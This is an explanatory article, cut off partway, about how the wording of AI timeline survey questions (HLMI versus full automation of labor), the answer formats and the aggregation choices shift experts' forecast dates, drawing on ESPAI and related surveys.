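# How to find out what experts mean when they answer AI timeline surveys

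## What AI timeline surveys ask and how an answer is formed

AI timeline surveys ask experts when machines will reach some level of ability, which survey researchers call the milestone. These surveys go back to the early 1970s. Policymakers rely on expert opinion when they plan for AI, so it matters how the experts understood the questions.

In a typical question from October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The instructions were to assume that science continues without major disruption, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. From the answers of 1,714 people,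 the team calculated a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Before giving a number, each respondent had to decide whether "every task" includes wiring a house or calming a frightened child, and whether the human workers are average or the best in their trade. They also had to decide whether a machine is better at a job if it outperforms people 999 times in a thousand but ruins the job the other time, and whether it is still unaided if a person writes its instructions every morning. Two people with identical views about the pace of AI research could answer these questions differently, and their dates would then differ too.

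The same survey included a nearly equivalent-looking question about automating all occupations, but respondents gave a date almost seventy years later. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

### The parts of a milestone definition

A full definition would specify at least seven things: the range of work, whether physical work counts, which humans the machine is compared with, how reliable it must be, how much it may cost, how much human help it may have, and whether the event is technical feasibility or adoption. No major survey has specified all seven.

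Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose this wording because they wanted a test of behaviour and a new term that would not associate the questionnaire with any camp. They avoided "human-level" because they considered it elusive and likely to provoke resistance. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most working people do. These can differ greatly, since a few occupations, such as driving and selling, employ many people, while hundreds of specialised ones employ few.

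The "typical human" standard is also a problem because a typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine could match one at surgery without being able to operate. Most respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon instead, but the wording allows either reading.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that resolved several of these ambiguities. Its milestone is reached when machines collectively outperform "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" on almost all economically relevant tasks. For surgery, the comparison is now clearly with a surgeon. "Almost all" means more than 90%, and the relevant tasks are those in O\*NET, a widely used dataset of the tasks that current occupations require. The definition still leaves unclear whether each task counts once or in proportion to the number of people who do it.

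| Part of the definition | Müller and Bostrom | Zhang and colleagues | Grace and colleagues (HLMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Most professions | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Every task |
| Physical work | No mention | Included through the task list | No mention, though "every" implies it |
| Human comparison | A typical human | Median human paid for the task in 2019 | "Human workers" |
| Reliability | "At least as well" | "Better" | "Better" |
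| Cost | No mention | No mention | Cheaper than human workers |
| Help from people | No mention | No mention | "Unaided" |
| Feasibility or adoption | The machine exists | Machines are able to do the tasks | Feasibility |
| Year of 50% chance | 2040 | 2060 | 2047 |

The change from "almost all" to "every" makes a larger difference than it may seem. Under the wording of Zhang and colleagues, the milestone can be reached even if AI can never do the hardest tenth of tasks. Under the HLMI wording, a single task that AI can't do delays the milestone, unless the respondent counts it under the exemption for work where being human is an advantage in itself. A respondent who extends that exemption to therapy, live music and the priesthood is forecasting a much easier milestone than one who applies it only to jury service.

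The strictest wording produced the middle of the three dates, so the dates don't follow the order of strictness either. But the surveys took place years apart and had different respondents, so these dates can't show how much the wording mattered.

Even a narrow milestone, such as writing a bestselling novel, can be feasible for AI before AI is actually used to reach it. The 2016 survey that Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues asked instead when the task would be "achieved and made public", because an outsider can check that. They recognized that a task cannot be achieved before it is feasible, so an earlier date in the new survey had to reflect a change in researchers' beliefs, while a later date might only reflect the delay between a task becoming feasible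 and someone doing it.

### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Later surveys have mostly gone to people who published at the large machine learning conferences.

The 2023 question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had recently published at leading venues. AI Impacts reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that almost all the questions match those of the two earlier rounds. This makes the rounds easier to compare, but any ambiguity in the earlier questions carries over.

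The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey (*Introducing LEAP*). Each month it surveys experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

AI experts may not already have an opinion about a particular milestone when a survey asks for one. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the timing of HLMI or something similar, only 7.6% said "a great deal". Most of the others probably worked out at least part of their answer while filling in the survey.

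### Four steps from question to number

Schwarz concludes in *Measurement*, a review of the psychology of self-reports, that people can rarely retrieve a finished opinion from memory and usually form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) gives the standard account of how they do this. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and turns that judgment into one of the answers on offer. *Cognitive Interviewing*, Hibben and de Jong's guide to interviews that examine how people understand survey questions, calls these steps comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. An expert answering a timeline question can go wrong at any of them.

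**Comprehension.** People who meet an unfamiliar term look for clues in the surrounding questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured it. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because they took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another obscure issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was. "High-level machine intelligence" is also unfamiliar, so a respondent who has just answered several questions about coding could easily take "every task" to mean every coding task.

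During **retrieval**, respondents recall only some of what they know about AI, because they spend only a minute or so on each question. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to drawing a sample in which the most accessible beliefs are over-represented. Someone who trains language models all week will easily recall last month's results but may not think of plumbing robots at all. Müller and Bostrom deliberately prompted recall by opening their questionnaire with a list of research approaches, from neural networks to whole brain emulation, and asking which would contribute most to HLMI. The question was partly meant to get respondents thinking about what HLMI involves before they estimated when it would arrive.

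**Judgment.** The respondent then has to combine these beliefs into a date. Averaging the pros and cons is a sensible way to form an attitude, but it is the wrong rule for a milestone that covers every task, because the milestone arrives only with the last task. Suppose a respondent expects machines to master legal research in 5 years, warehouse picking in 15 and house wiring in 40. Their answer for all three should be 40 years, but if they go by a general impression, they will answer somewhere near the average, which is 20.

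**Response.** Some people reach a judgment and then misreport it. When asked for a number of years from now, some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033 when they meant 10, and Grace and colleagues corrected these answers. They also discarded 555 of about 17,800 answers because the probability that a milestone had arrived fell over time, which is impossible. Other respondents reach a judgment that does not fit the form. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, and 16.5% of respondents ticked it when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, while Grace and colleagues kept their "never" answers and entered them as 100 million years.

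The four steps describe how people answer attitude questions. Forecasting 2050 is a different task, so the model is more useful as a list of places where errors can arise than as a description of how researchers think. It also barely covers effort. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) finds the approach still productive but notes that it neglects motivational and social sources of error. The 2023 ESPAI took an estimated median of 16 minutes and covered much besides timelines, so some respondents will have settled for the first number that seemed passable.

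### Reading, expectation and format

Two people may give different dates because they read the question differently, expect different futures, or answered in different formats. ESPAI uses two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years format, they see dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each format, and the fixed-years format produced systematically later dates.

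Research on everyday behaviour suggests one way this could happen. Schwarz describes a German study that asked people how much television they watched a day. When the answer scale ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% reported more than two and a half hours. When it ran from half an hour to two and a half, 16.2% did. People take the range of answers as a hint about what is normal. They may treat a list of dates the same way, but nobody has established that this happens in timeline surveys. Zhang and colleagues, who found the same format effect, leave its cause to future research.

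Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, answer a survey. Ana's answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and Ben's imply a 50% chance within 60. There are at least three possible explanations for this difference.

In one case, Ana and Ben both expect machines to do all desk work in 20 years and all manual work in 60. Ana answers 20 years because she takes "every task" to mean tasks done at a computer, while Ben takes it literally and answers 60. The 40 years between their answers are entirely an interpretation gap, which is the part of a difference that arises because people read a question differently.

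In another, both took the phrase literally, and Ana expects capable robots forty years sooner than Ben does. Survey readers usually assume that disagreements are of this kind.

Another possibility is that Ana and Ben read the question the same way and share the same rather vague expectations, but received different formats. Ana named 20 years for the 50% point directly. Ben was given the three dates and wrote 11%, 21% and 37%. The analysts estimated his 50% point by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through his three answers. The curve crosses 50% at about 60 years, two decades beyond the last date on his form. Ana might have written much the same as Ben if she had received his version.

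The 40 years are roughly the sum of a reading effect, an expectation effect and a format effect, and the survey reports only the total. Schwarz makes the same point about age groups, whose answers can differ because the groups truly differ, because they respond differently, or because of an unknown mixture of the two. Matching answers can be misleading too. If Ana read the question narrowly and expected slow progress, while Ben read it literally and expected fast progress, both could answer 2047 despite disagreeing about nearly everything. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the format effect across a whole sample, but it doesn't separate the reading effect from the expectation effect.

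Without evidence of how respondents read a question, it is hard to tell whether two groups disagree or have understood it differently. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, asked when machines would beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The pooled answers gave an even chance by 2026, whereas AI researchers in 2016, asked about every task, had given 2061. GovAI suspected that the different definitions did not explain the gap, because it seemed too large and because an earlier pilot, which GovAI described as using the researchers' definition, had also produced early dates. But wording could account for a gap of 35 years, since ESPAI respondents' answers have differed by more than sixty years between two questions that look nearly equivalent. And the pilot wording that GovAI prints refers to "the intelligence of an average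 human being", which is a lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. The American public may well have expected faster progress than the researchers did, but showing this would have required asking both groups the same question and checking that both understood it in the same way.

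## How much the answers change with the wording

The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) drew dates almost seventy years later than the HLMI question, and it is about occupations instead of tasks. HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues first told respondents to count an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". For both milestones, respondents had to ignore the advantages of simply being human and think about feasibility, not adoption.

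In theory, these milestones should arrive at about the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and reassuring patients. Fitting those tasks together is presumably a task as well. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do all of these. Grace and colleagues reason that reaching HLMI therefore seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

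### Tasks against occupations in three rounds

In the October 2023 round of ESPAI, 2,778 researchers answered at least one question. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each of them a random selection of the questions. Some got questions about HLMI and others got questions about FAOL. The groups differed in size, partly because Grace and colleagues considered some questions more important than others. The survey produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

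Respondents were randomly assigned to the HLMI or FAOL question, so the two groups should have had much the same expectations about AI, and a difference of several decades between their answers has to come from the questionnaire. But random assignment doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the words "task" and "occupation", because the questionnaires also differed in other ways. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could fully automate four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. Respondents who saw HLMI didn't get these earlier questions, and only they were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

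The gap has appeared in every round for which Grace and colleagues give both dates:

| Round | Answers on HLMI | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Answers on FAOL | Year of 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 97 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include some answers that later cleaning would have removed, and an appendix to the same paper lists 2138 instead of 2136 for that round. Neither matters much compared with the 75-year gap.

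The gap shrank by 35 years between 2022 and 2023, but this is weak evidence that researchers had begun to read the questions more alike. Only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022, and their answers varied enormously. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who named dates themselves, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The 50% date came about 12 years closer for HLMI (confidence interval 8 to 17 years) and about 38 years closer for FAOL (13 to 62 years). Both dates clearly moved, but the size of the FAOL change is uncertain by decades.

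AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024. Its announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" but gives no date for HLMI or FAOL, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed further.

Other answers from 2023 suggest that the problem extends beyond this pair of questions. Respondents also dated 39 single tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast that Grace and colleagues calculated gave this task an even chance of being feasible within 27 years, and HLMI an even chance within 24. But HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, including this one, so it can't come first. The same forecasts put the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, which is just as odd. Different people answered these questions,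 so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, no single set of beliefs about the future fits all of these dates if the definitions are taken literally.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines without asking for a date. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered since they started. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would have fifteen years to go at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

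This is only rough support for the HLMI date. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace probably overestimates the wait. On the other hand, the areas don't cover "every task". Speech recognition and reinforcement learning could both reach human level while machines still couldn't wire a house.

### Naming a date against naming a probability

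ESPAI also contains a cleaner comparison, between people who named dates (the fixed-probabilities format) and people who named probabilities (the fixed-years format). Both groups got the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction about science continuing. Each person kept one format throughout the survey.

For HLMI, 875 people answered in the fixed-probabilities format, where they were given probabilities and filled in the years. Their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. Another 837 people answered in the fixed-years format, where they were given the years and filled in the probabilities. Their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, so the change of format alone doubled the wait.

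The format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since roughly half the people asked about each received each format. But it makes the published HLMI date harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues don't know whether one format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The resulting forecast of 24 years, or 2047, falls between the 2040 and 2057 forecasts from the two formats.

The format effect also occurs with milestones that are much easier to picture, so vague wording is probably not its main cause. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, using the job of retail salesperson as an example. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers for the 50% date. The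 difference was even larger for high probabilities. The median respondent asked about 2073 gave a 90% chance, but more than 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 90% named an earlier date.

Presentation can affect answers about small probabilities far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was presented. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but presentation affects their answers too.

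### The raw answers

The dates so far come from curves that the analysts fitted to people's answers. Adamczewski also lists the raw answers, which show the effects of question and format without any fitting. Each cell below gives the median answer, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities: wait until a 50% chance | 20 years (7 to 50) | 70 years (20 to 200) |
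| Fixed-years: chance by the last date offered | 50% within 40 years (10% to 95%) | 10% within 50 years (0% to 60%) |

The last date on the form was 40 years ahead for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. It makes the contrast in the bottom row look smaller than it is, because the FAOL group gave a much lower probability even though their date was ten years later.

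The median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% on the HLMI question and 2% on the FAOL question. For 10 years ahead, it was 10% for HLMI and zero for FAOL.

The answers at the 10% level let us compare all four versions in years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years and of FAOL at 40. In the fixed-years format, the median probability was 10% at 10 years for HLMI and at 50 years for FAOL. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore added 35 or 40 years, depending on the format, while asking for probabilities instead of dates added 5 or 10, depending on the question. These differences are approximate, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 10%. Even so, the format affected the answers, and the choice between tasks and occupations had an effect several times as large.

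The two most extreme results show how much the answers depend on which version of the question a researcher receives. Researchers asked when HLMI would have an even chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. Others in the same field, surveyed in the same month, were asked how likely FAOL was within 50 years, and their median answer was only 10%.

The difference between the HLMI and FAOL answers is comparable in size to the disagreement among researchers who answered the same question, which is itself wide. In the fixed-probabilities format, an FAOL answer of 20 years was at the 15th percentile, among the most optimistic, while the same answer for HLMI was exactly average. An HLMI answer of 50 years was at the pessimistic end for that question, but still earlier than the median for FAOL. Sorting experts into optimists and pessimists by their dates is therefore unreliable unless they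 all answered the same version.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues turn these points into a single published date in three steps.

They begin by fitting a gamma curve to each person's points. This is a standard shape for waiting times, and it gives the probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived after t years. If the person's three answers are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer looks for the gamma curve with the smallest value of

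(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

For each future year, the analysts then average the probabilities from every person's curve. This produces one combined curve. Finally, they find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, which is 2047 for HLMI.

Half the respondents named dates, but averaging dates doesn't work because a date can be arbitrarily far away. In Adamczewski's list, the mean wait for a 50% chance is 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL. The FAOL figure almost certainly comes from a handful of people who answered "never", which the analysts entered as 100 million years. The HLMI figure is too small to include even one such answer, but a few extremely distant dates still pulled the mean far above the median of 20 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a probability can't exceed 100%, so no single respondent can dominate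 the average in this way.

**The fitted distribution** matters little. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. Sometimes it misses badly. One respondent considered a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98% for that date, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski blames the formula above, which treats this as a miss of about ten percentage points, no worse than confusing 50% with 60%. He prefers the log loss,

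−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))],

which penalises errors heavily when they turn a likely event into a near certainty. By his estimate, the original formula fits more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. He also tried more flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points. Yet neither change moved the combined curve much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. Someone who wants to know what one particular respondent believed should look at their three answers and ignore the gamma curve. For the overall date it hardly matters.

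The choice between **mean and median** matters more. Suppose five respondents give FAOL a 0%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 80% chance by 2040. The mean is about 23%, but the median is only 2%, because it doesn't depend on how far above the middle the two optimists are. For 2150, the same five might answer 5%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The one strong sceptic pulls the mean down to about 72%, while the median is 95%. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median was below the mean in early years and above it in later ones.

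The real FAOL answers are even more divided than the invented ones. For 2080 and 2100, the individual curves form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. An average of 50% for such a year means that about as many researchers are nearly sure FAOL will have happened as are nearly sure it won't have, not that the typical researcher puts the chance at 50%. Answers about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't form two clusters like this.

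The choice of average also changes the apparent size of the gap between the questions. In the combined curves, which use the mean, a 10% chance of HLMI comes in 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL in 2037, only ten years later. In the raw medians, those points are 35 or 40 years apart. Both gaps are correct, because a minority of optimists is enough to lift the mean for FAOL to 10% within fourteen years, even though the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave it only a 2% chance within twenty years. The mean is more useful for finding out whether anyone takes early automation seriously, and the median for finding out what a typical researcher thinks.

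Statisticians often recommend the geometric mean of odds instead, which gives more weight to confident answers. For answers of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This method fails on the ESPAI data because many people answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. If the analyst first raises answers below 10% to 10% and lowers answers above 90% to 90%, the method gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. So the ordinary mean in effect ignores how far below 10% or above 90% people's answers were, although half the respondents had to name dates for exactly those two probabilities.

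Adamczewski uses the median in his own forecast, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it largely because taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each probability.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski's most consequential change is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combine the answers. He resamples the FAOL answers so that both questions have equal weight, because otherwise HLMI would account for about 69% of the total, as more people saw it.

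| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116, which is close enough for this purpose. The pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the familiar HLMI date. But pooling alone can't explain why the bottom row's date for an 80% chance is earlier than the date for either question, because combining two groups can't by itself produce a result outside both. The earlier date must come from using the median, which removes the influence of the people who think full automation will take many centuries or never happen.

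Adamczewski's argument for pooling is partly practical. Most readers will remember a single number from a survey, whatever its authors intend, and publishing two lets them pick the one that suits them. To see which number others were citing, he checked the twenty articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

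Seven articles are a very small sample, and a search engine's ranking determined which ones came first. But AI Impacts had done the same thing in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which highlighted an even chance of HLMI in 37 years and openly described this as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. In that round, the forecast for FAOL was more than a century later. Someone who read only the headline would have had no reason to suspect that a similar question gave such a different result.

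The objection to pooling is that it averages answers to different questions. If the FAOL respondents had a different event in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski acknowledges a related complaint, that when answers depend this heavily on the wording, it may be wrong to say that experts disagree, because their opinion is undefined or unstable. He replies that combining things that are alike in some ways and different in others is normal in science. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already pool the two formats, so anyone who opposes pooling would have to separate those as well to be consistent.

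That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two formats share one definition while HLMI and FAOL have separate ones. Differences between answers in the two formats therefore come from how people reported them, and averaging is a reasonable way to deal with that. Nobody has established whether people took HLMI and FAOL to mean the same thing. The equal weighting is also a judgment. Counting every answer once would move the pooled date towards HLMI, and the evidence doesn't obviously favour an equal split over any other.

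For a newspaper that will print only one date, the pooled date is still probably better than the HLMI date alone, because it also reflects the FAOL answers. Adamczewski would rather see two points on the curve than one, and suggests describing full automation as unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. Pooling is the wrong way to find out what respondents meant, because it removes the difference that needs explaining, so the four groups in the table of raw answers are more useful kept apart.

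### Comparing one survey with another

Comparing surveys that defined the milestone differently might be a simpler way to study wording. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues looks like a good candidate because its milestone doesn't require the hardest tenth of tasks. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, but the survey's 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the dates researchers gave for HLMI in 2016 (2061) and 2022 (2060).

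Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey. In 2016, this group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2062. Three years later, with the easier definition, it gave a 50% chance by 2076. If respondents had paid close attention to the definitions and otherwise kept their views, the date should have moved earlier, but it moved fourteen years later. Perhaps these researchers had become more pessimistic about progress and the easier definition hid part of the change. They may equally have paid little attention to the definition in either year, or made a new guess that would have differed from the old one anyway. Comparing the two surveys doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the definition.

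Surveys with almost identical wording can still produce different dates. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and ChatGPT was released between them. If the definition had also changed, researchers might easily have attributed the whole shift to the new wording.

The mix of respondents also affects the answers. In 2023, researchers who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others did. A survey that recruited more of them would report an earlier date even if the wording and everyone's opinions stayed the same. Grace and colleagues expanded from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and could check whether the new venues changed the results. Within the 2023 answers, people from the original two venues and people from the four new ones differed by only about three months on HLMI and six years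 on FAOL. But this kind of check covers only characteristics that the survey recorded.

Random assignment avoids all of these problems. Within one round of ESPAI, the HLMI and FAOL groups answered in the same weeks, after the same news, and differed in background only by chance. The 69-year gap from a single month in 2023 is therefore better evidence that the questionnaire affects the answers than any comparison between Zhang and colleagues' date and an ESPAI date, even though the definitions in those two surveys differ more obviously.

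## Possible explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations

Read literally, the definitions don't allow FAOL to come after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. So for any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

In all three rounds, the researchers' combined forecasts for FAOL were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI. Yet FAOL could even come first, because some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between one's own children, aren't part of any occupation.

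### The premise behind the argument

The argument assumes that an occupation is just a task or a set of tasks. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) supports this assumption, since its definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines "could be built to carry out". The words "could be built" also make FAOL slightly easier to reach, because the HLMI question is about when HLMI will exist. If this difference affected the answers, it should have made the FAOL dates earlier.

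A respondent could still reasonably reject the premise. Imagine a job with 100 steps. A machine gets each step right 99% of the time and a person 98%, so the machine is better at every step. But the person notices and fixes nine out of ten of their mistakes, while the machine fixes none. The person then completes the job without a lasting error about 82% of the time, and the machine about 37%.

A literal reader would reply that noticing mistakes is also a task, so this machine can't yet do every task. The two then disagree about what "task" means, not about AI. Someone who rejects the premise can consistently put FAOL later than HLMI, but they still need a reason to put it decades later.

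### Different readings of the words

Perhaps respondents thought about feasibility for HLMI but adoption for FAOL. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. On the 2022 form, respondents given the fixed-years format were even asked how likely it is that full automation "will happen". In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues write that this misreading seemed possible from their experience testing the questions. They left the suggestion out of the version published in 2025.

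The instructions are evidence against the explanation that respondents were thinking about adoption when they answered the FAOL question. The FAOL page tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and repeats this when it asks them to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. The HLMI page gives the instruction only once. However, neither reminder on the FAOL page is next to the FAOL question.

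For slow adoption to account for the whole gap, employers would also have to keep hiring people for almost seventy years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Competition makes that hard to believe. If a firm automates everything except the chief executive's job, the human chief executive slows down the rest of the firm, and a rival that automates that job too can take its customers. Laws could protect some occupations for a long time, but probably not most of them in every country.

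Respondents may also have included **physical work** in occupations but not in tasks. The name "high-level machine intelligence" suggests thinking, whereas the FAOL page starts with truck drivers and surgeons. Grace and colleagues also mention this reading in the preprint, again based on question testing.

But other answers suggest that researchers didn't see physical work as the main obstacle. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people in the 2023 survey expected to be automated last. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sport and media (39). Building trades and factory work were not in the top five. Respondents also expected AI researchers to be automated later than surgeons.

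The forecasts for physical tasks were fairly early too. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house within 17, sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI. These answers don't entirely rule out the physical reading, since healthcare includes surgery, some science requires skilled hands, and people may have named computer work because they know its difficulties best. Still, if researchers thought robotics would delay full automation for most of a century, more of them should have named manual jobs.

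A third possible explanation is that respondents interpret "task" narrowly. Machine learning researchers often use the word for something well specified, such as transcribing speech, with a clear way to score the result. The survey's list of "AI tasks" uses it this way too. An occupation also includes vague responsibilities, such as deciding what is worth doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Someone could expect machines to master everything with a clear specification by 2047 and still expect whole jobs to take them much longer.

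One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In the combined forecast, this had an even chance of happening within 19 years, but the full automation of AI researchers was more than 24 years away, later than HLMI. These forecasts are compatible because a researcher's job involves more than writing one paper on a question someone else has chosen. They suggest that respondents considered the rest of the job hard, which must be true if the narrow reading of "task" is to explain the gap.

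On the other hand, the HLMI definition refers to "every task" and compares machines with human workers. Its example of a task in which being human is an advantage is jury service, a broad task that involves judging whether witnesses are honest and debating the verdict with other jurors. A respondent would have to overlook these clues. Even so, this is probably the best single explanation on the current evidence, because it doesn't require respondents to ignore a direct instruction and it fits their belief that research and management will be among the last jobs to be automated.

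### Differences between the questionnaires

Only the HLMI question excludes major disruption to science, so the FAOL dates may be later because respondents allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption this would take. Suppose both groups expected the same progress in an undisturbed world, and let d be the chance that a disruption has prevented automation by a given year. Then

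P(FAOL) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI).

When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, FAOL had a 20% chance of arriving by 2051 and HLMI had just over a 50% chance, so d would have to be about 60%. By 2110 the chances were 50% and 80%, which makes d about 38%. The chance that a permanent halt has happened can't fall over time, so many of the disruptions would have to be temporary.

AI researchers probably didn't think a disruption on this scale was more likely than not by mid-century. In the same survey, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Disruption is a much broader category that includes events unrelated to AI, but 60% is still far higher than these figures. The FAOL group also never saw the clause, so they would have had to think of disruptions unprompted. The clause may account for a few years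 of the gap, but probably not for most of it.

**The earlier questions** on the FAOL page are a more promising explanation. Respondents estimate dates for four occupations, and then for one of the last to be automated, so they think about the hardest case just before estimating a date for FAOL. People asked about HLMI didn't get these questions, so they may have relied on a general impression of how fast AI is improving. In that case, both groups might understand the milestones in the same way and differ only in how carefully they worked out a date.

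The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this idea. The comparison of 50% dates that Grace and colleagues made between the two rounds also covered single occupations:

| Milestone | How much closer the 50% date came |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | No clear change |
| Retail salesperson | 3 years |
| Surgeon | 6 years |
| AI researcher | 22 years |
| Occupation named as among the last | 32 years |
| FAOL | 38 years |

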